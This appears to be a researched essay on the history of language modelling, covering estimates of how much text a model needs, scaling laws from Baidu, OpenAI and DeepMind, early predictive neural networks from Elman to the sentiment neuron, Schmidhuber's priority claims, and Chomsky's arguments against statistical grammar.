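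In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer, of Bell Communications Research, estimated the capacity of human memory from behaviour instead of counts of brain cells. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle 1988) explains his method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. He compared their scores with those of people who had not seen the material, converted the difference into bits and divided by study time. He got about two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, this adds up to somewhat more than 10^9 bits, accurate to perhaps a factor of ten.

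Merkle concluded that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than already existed, if anyone knew how to organise it. The estimate covers what people retain, which is much less than what they take in. Someone reading 250 words a minute reads about 25 characters a second, and so retains less than a tenth of the information even if the text is compressed to one bit per character. At that rate, a person who learned only by reading would need to read more than 12 billion characters to retain a billion bits.

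In *The Cost of Natural Language Modeling*, written around 2000, Mahoney plotted over 30 published language models by their size and the bits per character they needed. Larger models predicted better. By extending the trend to Shannon's range for human prediction, 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, he estimated that a model would need 10^8 to 10^10 characters of training text to reach it. He took this as a sign that the AI problem was close to solved.

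He also acknowledged that the trend was hard to see because different researchers had built the models in different ways. He wanted a smooth series of results from one good model trained on increasing amounts of text, but the only such series he had came from a rather poor compressor.

Mahoney chose a gigabyte of text for his benchmark. Compressed to one bit per character, that is a billion bits, which matches Turing's figure for a machine's memory and Landauer's for a person's. Mahoney also estimated that a person processes about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime of reading, writing, talking and listening for several hours a day. Three hours a day at ordinary speaking speed for seventy years comes to about four gigabytes, so his estimate is reasonable as a rough figure. The agreement between these numbers is not very significant, because a machine's memory, a person's memory and a person's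 exposure to language need not be the same size.

Mahoney gave two reasons against a larger benchmark. Computers of the time lacked the memory for one, and he thought more text would lead to inferior models. People can judge a sentence they have never seen by applying grammar and meaning. With a collection as large as Google's, he wrote, a program could instead count how often the sentence occurred. Such a program would need far more text than it should need.

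### A billion parameters in a childhood

The number of probabilities that counting can require is a much bigger problem than its inefficiency. In *Finitary Models of Language Users*, the psychologist George Miller and Noam Chomsky (1963) considered a model that predicts each word from the previous k words, with a separate probability for every possible sequence. With a vocabulary of D words, it can need as many as D^k probabilities.

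Miller and Chomsky asked how many preceding words, k, a predictor would need to use, and how large its vocabulary, D, would have to be. In a sentence that begins "The people who called and wanted to rent your house" and ends "are from California", the plural verb "are" depends on "people", fifteen words earlier. So k must be at least 15, and a speaker surely knows at least 1,000 words, which gives 1,000^15, or 10^45, parameters. Even if people learn sequences of grammatical categories instead, with about four categories possible at each point, there are still 4^15, or about 10^9, parameters. The learner would also have to encounter each sequence several times to estimate its probability. They concluded that nobody could seriously propose that a child learns 10^9 parameters "in a childhood lasting only 10^8 seconds", which is a little over three years.

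This argument is right about models that store counts, and it also resolves Mahoney's concern. GPT-3's training text contained about 200 billion words, so it could include only a tiny fraction of 10^45 possible sequences. Counting whole sentences therefore remains a poor strategy even with a larger collection, because most sentences longer than a few words are still new.

In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, written after a 2011 symposium, Peter Norvig replied to the argument that childhood is too short to learn a statistical model's parameters. He wrote that nobody thinks a child learns them one at a time. A statistical learner can set huge numbers of near-zero probabilities together, then adjust the higher ones as evidence arrives. Norvig also thought that adult speakers know billions of facts about language, such as that people call an important football match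 "the big game" and not "the large game".

The GPT models support Norvig's view. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, slightly more than the number Miller and Chomsky thought impossible to learn, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. A transformer uses the same parameters in every context instead of setting one aside for each sequence, so each token of training text can adjust nearly all of them. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, whereas Miller and Chomsky assumed that each parameter would need several examples of its own. Their objection holds for the model they analysed, but a large number of parameters is not an obstacle in itself. Chomsky's other arguments against statistical models are more about grammar than quantity.

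### Researchers who wanted more data

By 2001 some language researchers suspected that the field was using far too little text. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, noted that hundreds of billions of words were available online, while researchers usually trained and compared programs on a million words or less. Their task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". The training text needs no hand labelling, since well-edited text already contains the right word. The program guesses that word from the words around it, so the task is a small case of text prediction.

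Banko and Brill trained several kinds of program on up to a billion words and averaged the results over ten sets of confusable words. Each time the data was multiplied by the same factor, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount, and it was still rising at a billion words. They suggested that researchers reconsider how much time and money they spent on better algorithms compared with more text. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, they tried to find the point at which existing methods would stop benefiting from more data. They mentioned hundreds of billions of words, about as much as OpenAI used for GPT-3 nineteen years later, but made no claim about intelligence.

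*A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* (2002) found that even a billion words was not always enough. The measured frequencies of many single words settled down over that much text, but some did not. A billion words is therefore also too few to give reliable frequencies for long sequences.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (announced in Pereira, 2009), Alon Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, colleagues at Google, urged researchers to make use of data instead of acting as if the goal were to write elegant theories. They reasoned that although English has infinitely many possible sentences, people care about only a finite number of distinctions, so for many tasks "a billion or so examples" come close to covering everything a program needs (quoted in the blog post *Semantic interpretation and the effectiveness of big data*, 2009).

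This view was right about the value of data but wrong about how data would help. GPT-3 could use a made-up word after reading one definition, and no closed set of examples would have contained that word. Google also already had plenty of text. Norvig took spelling statistics from a trillion words of English, about five times as many as GPT-3 read. He found that "ie" is nearly four times as common as "ei", and that it is still more common after a "c", contrary to the old spelling rule. Counting letters in a trillion words gives only facts about letters, so the kind of learner matters as well as the amount of text.

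### The learning curves of 2017

In December 2017, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published the smooth series that Mahoney had wanted. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data. The work took roughly 50 years of computing time on graphics processors. For each amount of data, they searched for the network size that gave the lowest error on new examples. The results followed a power law,

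ε(m) = α · m^β

where ε is the error, m is the amount of training data, α depends on the problem and the network, and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls.

For models that predict words, β was about −0.066. The training text ranged from 0.1% to 40% of a standard collection of roughly 0.8 billion words, so the largest run used about 300 million words. At this rate, doubling the text lowers the log loss by 4.4%, and ten times the text lowers it by 14%. Halving the loss would take almost 39,000 times as much text. Older theory had suggested β = −0.5, at which four times as much text would halve the loss.

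The exponent hardly depended on the network's design. Two different kinds of recurrent network gave nearly the same value, and making one deeper shifted the whole curve by about 1.5% without changing its slope. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better designs lower the error by a fixed proportion, while more data lowers it predictably. They expected every curve to flatten eventually, because no data is fully predictable, but none of their real tasks had reached that point.

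"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" (2017) presented its curves as a way to plan products, data collection and computer hardware, and made no claim about general intelligence. Extending its language-modeling curve from 300 million words to GPT-3's 200 billion gives a loss about 35% lower. That forecasts a moderately better word predictor, but nobody could have worked out from the curve that it would translate, do arithmetic and learn tasks from examples.

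### What the models read

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text and GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. It has not disclosed the figure for GPT-4, but a widely repeated 2023 estimate from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis is about 13 trillion tokens, counting text again each time it was reused in training. Among developers of open models, Meta reported more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, DeepSeek 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba about 36 trillion for Qwen3. The table uses four characters per token and six per word, including the space.

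| Text | Characters | Multiple of one gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Mahoney's estimate, low end | 100 million | 0.1 |
| Mahoney's estimate, high end | 10 billion | 10 |
| Confusable-word experiments, 2001 | 6 billion | 6 |
| Largest word-prediction run at Baidu, 2017 | 1.8 billion | 2 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 40 billion | 40 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 1.2 trillion | 1,200 |
| GPT-4, 2023, outside estimate | 52 trillion | 52,000 |
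| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 59 trillion | 59,000 |
| Llama 3, 2024 | at least 60 trillion | at least 60,000 |
| Qwen3, 2025 | 144 trillion | 144,000 |

Mahoney asked how much text a model needs to predict English as well as people do, and on that question his estimate was better than the table suggests. GPT-2 reached that level with four times as much text as the top of his range, and a compressor has since done so with one gigabyte. But he was wrong to suppose that a machine at that level would mean AI was nearly solved. GPT-2 could barely summarise a news story, and GPT-3, which could do much more, was trained on 120 times as much text as his highest figure.

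### Scaling laws

In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, OpenAI researchers published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). It extends the approach of the Baidu study to transformers. When the text is ample, the loss depends on the number of parameters N, and when the model is large enough, it depends on the number of training tokens D:

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076 and L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095

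N₀ and D₀ are constants. Ten times as many parameters lower the loss by about 16%, and ten times as many tokens lower it by about 20%, provided the other quantity is not limiting performance. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more computing power to use most of it for larger models. With ten times the computing power, a developer would train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI roughly followed this approach with GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and was trained on about 30 times as much text.

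GPT-3's loss landed close to the predicted curve, which surprised many people who followed the field. The essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* says its author had expected gains to fade at about 100 billion parameters. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), many people at first found the GPT-3 paper disappointing, and researchers were soon saying they had predicted it all along.

DeepMind changed the advice on text in 2022. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted a single formula to their losses:

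L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The loss is in nats per token, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The constant 1.69 is the estimated loss of a perfect predictor on that text. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, the formula can be used to work out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. DeepMind compared its earlier model Gopher with Chinchilla, which took about as much compute to train.

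| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

DeepMind's Chinchilla was a quarter of the size of Gopher but was trained on almost five times as much text. It scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60%, though DeepMind's formula for loss predicts a gap of only about 0.02 bits per character between the two models. In the same formula, limited text adds four times as much to GPT-3's loss as limited size does, so OpenAI had used too little text for a model that large. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed DeepMind's data and found that the published constants fitted it poorly, but supported the practical rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

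*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* used this work to forecast that the parameter counts of ordinary transformers would stop rising at the level of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Llama 3 fits the forecast. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, but Meta trained it on about twenty times as much text as Google used for PaLM.

Scaling laws let a developer estimate a model's loss before training it and decide how to split the budget between model size and training text. The Baidu study was the first to offer such a method for language models, although Mahoney had tried to draw a similar curve. The laws do not predict particular abilities. Loss fell smoothly between the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and the full model, but Brown and colleagues found that the smaller model got two-digit sums right only about half the time, while the full model was nearly always right.

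### Enough for grammar and enough for broad ability

Miller and Chomsky asked how a child learns the patterns of a language, which is a much smaller achievement than competence across many tasks. The BabyLM Challenge, a research contest that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from the amount of language a child encounters. Its organisers estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, so the main contest allows 100 million words, about what a child has encountered by the early teens. A smaller contest allows 10 million. The text includes transcribed speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles. GPT-3 was trained on 200 billion words, about 2,000 times the main contest's limit.

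One of the main tests, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people agree with the expected answer about 89% of the time. GPT-2 scored about 82% after training on 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 contest, scored about 86% after training on 100 million words, or roughly 0.6 gigabytes, and about 81% after 10 million.

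Miller and Chomsky's 10^8 seconds of childhood would contain roughly 6 to 22 million words, so the smaller contest is close to the case they thought hopeless. Mahoney's range of 10^8 to 10^10 characters is about right for this kind of grammar test. Most of the extra text GPT-2 was trained on did not improve its grammar. However, GPT-BERT was also trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, so it is not a pure next-word predictor. Its designers also had years of experience with larger models to draw on, and a sentence pair is a simpler test than a conversation.

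The same models do much worse on knowledge of the world. In EWoK, another test in the 2024 contest, a model must choose which of two similar sentences makes sense in a described situation, for example whether someone who sees a piano on their left must turn left or right to face it. Guessing again scores 50%. GPT-BERT scored about 55% after 10 million words and 58% after 100 million, while people score about 95%. A childhood's worth of words was therefore enough to teach these models a good deal of grammar but very little about the world.

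People acquire broad ability with at most a few gigabytes of language, so general intelligence cannot require trillions of characters of text. But people also see, move and act, and others answer their questions, as was true of the child in Miller and Chomsky's argument. GPT-3, which learned only by predicting text, was trained on about 1,200 gigabytes. Nobody has shown how much less text a better learner would need.

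## Predictive neural networks from 1990 to 2017

An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences, so it can use only what it has counted. A neural network adjusts a fixed set of numbers to improve its predictions, and what it learns from one sentence can help it predict sentences it has not seen. It can therefore learn much more from the same text. Most people who built predictive neural networks between 1990 and 2017 were working on speech, memory or control, but a few also wrote about what they thought good prediction would lead to.

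### Why counting fails

Miller and Chomsky had shown that a language has far too many possible word sequences to count. Practical n-gram models therefore usually predicted each word from only the previous two, and used even shorter sequences when the longer one was new. Such a model cannot detect a bracket that opened ten words ago. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) points out that it also treats every word as unrelated to every other, so counting "The cat is walking in the bedroom" does not help it predict "A dog was running in a room".

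A recurrent network replaces the counts with a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates after each piece of text:

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + V hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the current word or character, hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous one, W and V are learned weights, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. Another set of weights turns hₜ into a prediction of the next word or character. The state stays the same size however long the text is, so the network has to learn what to keep. For example, one number in the state might come to record that a bracket is open, without recording the words that followed it.

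Recurrent networks are hard to train to use words from much earlier in a text. To correct a wrong prediction, the training method sends an error signal back through every step between the prediction and the earlier word that the network should have used. If each step shrinks the signal by a fifth, about 1% of it is left after 20 steps.

### Elman's network

In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next item in a sequence from the current item and a copy of the network's own previous hidden state. The next item served as the correct answer, so the data needed no labels. In one test, the items were 4,963 letters from simple sentences, run together without spaces. After ten passes through them, the network's errors were large at the start of each word and shrank as the word went on, so the peaks in error were a fairly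 good guide to where words began.

Another test used 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", built from 29 words. Each word had a code that gave no hint of its meaning. Exact prediction was impossible, since many words can follow "woman", but after six passes through the sentences the network's predictions were close to the true frequencies of the possible next words. Elman then averaged the hidden states for each word and grouped the averages by similarity. Nouns separated from verbs, living things from objects, people from animals, and food from breakable things. He also replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the network without further training. "Zog" took the place that "man" had held among the groups.

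Part of that result is automatic because the hidden state also reflects the preceding words, which were the same for "zog" as for "man". Elman knew that averaging could create false groups, so he repeated the main analysis on every individual state and found the same groups. He also cautioned that prediction "is not the major goal of the language learner", and repeated a colleague's joke that the network's task was like learning a language by listening to the radio.

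### Schmidhuber's world model and history compressor

At the same time, Jürgen Schmidhuber in Munich was using prediction to help an agent choose its actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* describes his 1990 system of two recurrent networks. The model network learned to predict the agent's next inputs, including "pain" and "pleasure" signals, from its current inputs and latest action. It was trained on the squared difference between the predicted and actual inputs. The controller network chose the actions. Because the model linked actions to later pain, the training method could work backwards through it to find changes to the controller that would reduce the pain. Hutter later made the same division between predicting and choosing in AIXI.

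The results were modest. In 20 of 30 runs, the system learned to behave like a one-bit memory within a million time steps. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, it improved from about 25 steps before failure to more than 1,000 in some trials, but for the best results Schmidhuber gave it exact equations for the cart instead of a learned model.

His next system, from 1991, is the one he now connects with ChatGPT. In *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions*, Schmidhuber advises readers to "train a network to predict its next input from the previous ones", whatever the final goal. Correctly predicted inputs add no information, so a second network needs only the inputs that the first failed to predict and the times at which they occurred. He called this history compression.

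Suppose that d is always followed by ii, b by a, and g by uuu, as in another of Elman's tests, and that the lower network has learned this but cannot predict the consonants.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | d | i | i | b | a | g | u | u | u |
| Lower network's guess | none | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | right |
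| Passed to the higher network | d, 1 | | | b, 4 | | g, 6 | | | |

The higher network receives three letters instead of nine. Anyone with a copy of the lower network can rebuild the whole line from them, just as Shannon's identical twin could rebuild a passage from the wrong guesses. If the consonants also follow a pattern, such as d, b, g repeated, the higher network can learn it easily. The b comes three steps after the d in the original text but only one step after it in the compressed version, so the error signal has a shorter distance to travel. A third network can then receive whatever the second fails to predict, and so on.

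A variant used two networks. An "automatizer" learned to predict the next input, and a "chunker" received only the inputs that the automatizer failed to predict. The automatizer also learned to predict the chunker's internal state. As it absorbed what the chunker had learned, it mispredicted fewer inputs, and ideally the chunker became unnecessary. In a test where the relevant events were 20 steps apart, ordinary training made no progress in over a million sequences, while most runs of the two-network system needed fewer than 5,000. The sequences were artificial strings of symbols, though, and the paper doesn't suggest using the method on a large collection of text.

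### Predicting real text

A few years later, Schmidhuber and Heil tried prediction on real text in *Predictive Coding with Neural Nets*. Their network took the previous five characters of a newspaper article and gave probabilities for the next one, which an arithmetic coder used to compress the text. They trained it on 40 articles from a Munich newspaper to minimize squared error. It compressed new articles by a factor of 2.72, compared with 2.29 for gzip, or about 2.9 bits per character against 3.5. The network had about 207,000 weights, whereas a table covering every six-character sequence would have needed 262 billion entries. However, the network was roughly a thousand times slower than the standard programs. Schmidhuber and Heil expected longer windows and recurrent networks to do better.

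Bengio and colleagues predicted words rather than characters. Their network stored a learned list of numbers for each word, between 30 and 100 in most experiments. It took the lists for the previous few words as input, gave a probability for each possible next word, and was trained on log loss. Words used in similar ways ended up with similar lists. The sentence about the cat has six places where a near-equivalent could go ("a" for "the", "dog" for "cat" and so on), so training on it also makes 63 other sentences more likely. With 17,000 words, 60 numbers per word, four words of context and 50 hidden units, such a network has about 6 million parameters, while a table of five-word sequences would need more than 10^21 entries. Their network beat the best n-gram models on two collections of text. They intended it for speech recognition, translation and information retrieval.

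Their network still had a fixed window. In 2010 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues went back to Elman's design, training a network to predict the next word from the current word and the network's previous state. A speech recogniser using this network made about 18% fewer word errors on *Wall Street Journal* recordings than one using an n-gram model trained on the same amount of text.

A year later, Sutskever, Martens and Hinton trained a network of 4.9 million parameters to predict the next character (*Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2011). Each character determined how the network's hidden state changed. Training took five days on eight graphics processors. On Wikipedia the network needed 1.60 bits per character, which was better than the best comparable method at 1.66 but worse than PAQ, Mahoney's compressor, at 1.51. (PAQ has some connection to Schmidhuber, since Mahoney (2000)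 says that his neural compressor follows the approach of Schmidhuber and Heil.) Given seven words from a sentence in *Anna Karenina* in scrambled order, with two words of context on either side, the network rated the right order most probable 34% of the time, out of 5,040 possible orders.

The network's use of brackets was more telling. It could close a bracket 30 characters after opening it, which a model based on counts could do only with statistics on 31-character sequences. When Sutskever and colleagues gave it "(ABC et al", the start of a citation to a made-up author, it treated the text differently from "ABC et al" without the bracket. The bracket made no difference to PAQ or the other rival program. The prose that the network generated was mostly grammatical but made no sense.

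Hinton said in a 2012 lecture on this model that recurrent networks improved faster than other methods as the amount of text grew, which would make them very hard to beat. His prediction held for neural networks in general, but transformers later overtook recurrent networks.

### Pre-training and the sentiment neuron

In 2015 Andrew Dai and Quoc Le of Google used prediction to prepare a recurrent network for other tasks. They trained it first on unlabelled text, either to predict the next word or to reproduce a passage it had just read, and then on labelled examples. It beat an identical network that started from random weights, and set records on several text classification tests. In 2018 OpenAI used the same two steps for GPT-1.

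Rafał Józefowicz and colleagues at Google showed in 2016 that recurrent networks could predict text better with more computing power. On a standard collection of roughly 0.8 billion words, their best single model lowered the log loss from about 5.7 to 4.9 bits per word. They also argued that an accurate language model learns a fair amount of the knowledge in its training text, and might help with question answering, translation and summarising. OpenAI tested GPT-2 on all three tasks in 2019.

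In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a recurrent network with 4,096 hidden units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Training took a month on four graphics processors. They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its hidden state to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The classifier scored 91.8% on one standard test, up from the previous best of 90.2% by a combination of 30 models. It needed only 232 labelled examples to match that earlier system, which had used 6,920.

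Among the units the classifier used, Radford and colleagues found one that tracked whether a review was favourable. Using that unit alone, they could classify 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at its positive or negative extreme, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews to match. The natural explanation is that a reviewer's opinion helps to predict the reviewer's next words, so a network that predicts well ends up tracking it.

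The sentiment unit matters less than its fame suggests, because the network also stored information about sentiment in other units. When Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the unit in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, the classifier got only slightly worse, and sometimes better. A classifier using 100 random units from the same network did better than one using the sentiment unit alone. The network's knowledge was also narrow. On restaurant and business reviews it did slightly worse than a simple classifier based on counts of word sequences up to five words long, and it was poor at judging whether two image captions meant similar things.

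Comparing its training with that of earlier and later models shows why.

| System | Text it learned from | Amount | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elman, 1990 | Artificial sentences | 27,354 words | About 32,000 |
| Schmidhuber and Heil | One newspaper | 400,000 to 800,000 characters | About 207,000 |
| Sutskever and colleagues, 2011 | Wikipedia | About 90 million characters | 4.9 million |
| Radford and colleagues, 2017 | Product reviews | 38 billion characters | About 82 million |
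| GPT-2, 2019 | Varied web pages | 40 billion characters | 1.5 billion |

The 2017 network was trained on almost as much text as GPT-2. GPT-2's extra ability must therefore come mostly from its more varied text, larger size and different design, though nobody has separated their contributions.

### What the builders expected

Hardly any of these papers mention general intelligence. The clearest exception is one sentence by Sutskever and colleagues in 2011, which begins "More speculatively" and quotes Hutter's view that perfect text compression requires an understanding "equivalent to intelligence". They argue that a model can improve somewhat by learning that "milk" often follows "cow", but that beyond a certain point it can improve only by understanding the text more deeply. At the end of the paper, they add that brute force alone might be enough for much better performance with "millions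 of units and billions of connections".

They meant better performance only at modelling text. Still, their remark about billions of connections was right about scale, since GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and their argument about meaning was right in direction. Hutter and Mahoney had made that argument before, but Sutskever acted on it as an author of the sentiment paper and the GPT-1 paper.

OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), which announced that work, makes bolder claims about method. It calls the result a "general property of certain large neural networks" trained to predict the next step, and suggests that training such networks on large amounts of data may be a good way to get systems that need few labels. It also proposes training on more varied text, as OpenAI later did with GPT-2. These forecasts pointed in the right direction and were roughly right about the kind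 of text to use. They concern what a network learns that is useful for later tasks, and do not suggest that a predictor could do those tasks directly from a written request. Radford and colleagues had not forecast the sentiment result itself, and were "very surprised" that predicting characters led to such a concept.

In *On Learning to Think*, Schmidhuber (2015) wrote that real brains are more powerful than his earlier networks partly because they learn a predictive model of the world. He proposed pairing such a model with a controller trained by reward. The proposal was aimed at general problem solving, but its data are an agent's experience and it depends heavily on the reward. In June 2015, a LessWrong post linked to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, an essay on networks that generate text, and announced that "strong AI may be near", but it gave no date or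 method that anyone could check.

### Did the 1991 work anticipate ChatGPT?

Schmidhuber has since cited his history compressor as an early example of pre-training, the P in ChatGPT. He also claims priority for a relative of attention, the operation a transformer uses to draw on earlier words. His case is strong in places. Under the scoring rules, only the 1991 wording counts. It recommends training on prediction first, whatever the goal, to make later supervised or reinforcement learning easier.

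The claim about attention rests on a separate report of March 1991 on "fast weights". In that system, one network changes the weights of another while it runs. At each step i it produces two lists of numbers, kᵢ and vᵢ, and adds their product to a weight matrix M. When the system later needs to retrieve something, it multiplies M by a third list, q:

M q = Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q)

So each stored vᵢ contributes in proportion to how well kᵢ matches q. A transformer does almost the same with its keys, values and queries. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) shows that the two are equivalent for a simplified, "linear" form of attention. Ordinary attention first passes the match strengths through a softmax, which favours the strongest. Two items with strengths 3 and 1 would get proportional shares of 75% and 25%, but they get 88% and 12% after the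 softmax. Fast weights also store all items in one matrix of fixed size, so the items begin to interfere as more are added, while an ordinary transformer keeps a separate entry for each token.

| Idea from 1991 | What happened in the GPT models |
|---|---|
| Pre-training by predicting the next input | Carried over |
| Pre-training as preparation for a later task | True of GPT-1, but GPT-3 did many tasks without any further training |
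| Higher networks receive only surprises | Not used; every layer processes every token |
| One network absorbs what another has learned | Not used in GPT-2 or GPT-3, though now common for making small models |
| Fast weights | Similar in form to attention, without the softmax |

History compression, the main idea of the 1991 paper, is therefore the part that did not last. For most of the period, Schmidhuber himself did not treat pre-training as the way forward. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), he wrote that a later kind of recurrent network, the LSTM, eventually matched the 1991 system without pre-training and learned tasks that the older system could not. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), his survey of the field, describes pre-training as having made a difficult classification task learnable. Neither work would have led a reader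 to conclude that the next step was to pre-train on data from across the internet.

There is also little evidence in the citations that Schmidhuber's history compressor and fast weights influenced the later networks. The 2011 paper by Sutskever and colleagues cites the LSTM but not the history compressor, and the sentiment paper cites no work by Schmidhuber. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer cites the LSTM but not fast weights. The researchers may still have known of these ideas, and reviewers can fairly call the omissions careless. But there is good evidence that Schmidhuber influenced this work in other ways. He and Sepp Hochreiter published the LSTM in 1997, and Dai and Le, Józefowicz, and the sentiment paper all used a version of it. Bengio and colleagues also named Schmidhuber's text compressor as related work.

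Critics of his claims tend to argue more about what deserves credit than about dates. Yann LeCun said in a 2022 interview that having an idea, making it work on a toy problem and making it work on a real one are different achievements, and that it is ridiculous to give all the credit to whoever had the idea first. *Five Months in Munich*, by akmaier, is more sympathetic and accepts the formal link between fast weights and linear attention as more than an analogy. But it also aims, according to its subtitle, to revisit 1991 "Without Erasing the Decades That Made It Scale".

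Schmidhuber said very early, and correctly, that learning to predict is good general preparation for other tasks. In 1991 he made no claim about scale, and his data were strings of symbols. He was mostly wrong about mechanism if judged by the history compressor, but partly right if judged by fast weights.

### What the transformer changed

The transformer came from work on translation. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio added attention to a recurrent translator, so that it could look back at particular words of the original sentence instead of relying on a single summary of it. In June 2017 a team at Google removed the recurrent part and kept the attention.

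The transformer removed two limits of recurrent networks. A recurrent network has to fit everything it may need later into its hidden state, while a transformer can directly access a word 1,000 positions back. A recurrent network must also process a training passage in order, since each state depends on the one before. A transformer can process all positions at the same time, which suits graphics processors and makes it practical to train on far more text. The drawback is that 1,000 tokens require about 500,000 comparisons in each attention step. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones.

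GPT-1 was trained to minimize log loss on the next token, as recurrent language models had been for years, so the older arguments about what prediction requires apply equally to it.

Nobody discussed here forecast that the transformer would be the way to make text prediction work. Sutskever and colleagues imagined much bigger recurrent networks. In April 2017, two months before the transformer, OpenAI thought its network was forgetting information over hundreds or thousands of characters. This was a good diagnosis, but the suggested remedy was hierarchical networks working at several speeds, an idea similar to Schmidhuber's 1991 hierarchy. The closest anyone came to a forecast was the subtitle of Schmidhuber's fast-weights report, "An alternative to recurrent nets", but he spent most of the following decades on recurrent nets.

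## Whether a statistical predictor can learn grammar and rules

While engineers were building predictive networks, many linguists thought that prediction was the wrong way to study grammar. Their reasons go back to Noam Chomsky. According to Manning's *Probabilistic Syntax* (2002), Chomsky's early remarks killed off interest in probabilistic methods for syntax. He made four claims that later writers often treat as one: that a statistical model must treat all unseen sentences alike, that a machine with a limited number of internal states cannot produce English, that probability gives no insight into syntax, and that the "probability of a sentence" is a useless notion. These claims rest on different premises, and some have held up much better than others.

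### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words backwards, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognise only the first as grammatical. They also read it with normal intonation and remember it more easily. Chomsky assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English, so he argued that any statistical model would have to reject both as "equally 'remote' from English". He concluded that speakers' ability to tell them apart does not rest on statistics.

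Chomsky's argument also assumes that a model gives zero probability to whatever it has not seen. Pereira (2000) points out in *Formal grammar and information theory* that this holds only if the model's probabilities are simply the observed frequencies. Statisticians already had methods, now called smoothing, for moving a little probability from events they had seen to events they had not. I. J. Good published one in 1953, which he owed to Turing. Chomsky's factual premise was also doubtful. Peter Norvig reports in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that every pair of neighbouring words in the two strings had occurred before.

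### Pereira's sixteen classes

Smoothing lets a model accept an unseen pair of words, but the simplest kinds do little to separate a sensible unseen pair from a silly one. Pereira used a model that predicts each word y from the previous word x by way of a hidden class c:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x), summed over 16 classes

The model uses the previous word to assign a probability to each class, and each class assigns a probability to each possible next word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a class made up mostly of nouns has a probability of 0.8 after "green", and that "ideas" has a probability of one in 2,000 within that class. Then "ideas" has a probability of at least 0.0004 after "green", even if the two never appear together in the training text. No one defines the classes in advance. Training starts from a guess, estimates which class probably links each pair of adjacent words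 in the text, adjusts the probabilities to match, and repeats. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table of all pairs would need 100 million entries, while the class model needs about 320,000, so it has to reuse what it learns about one word for others.

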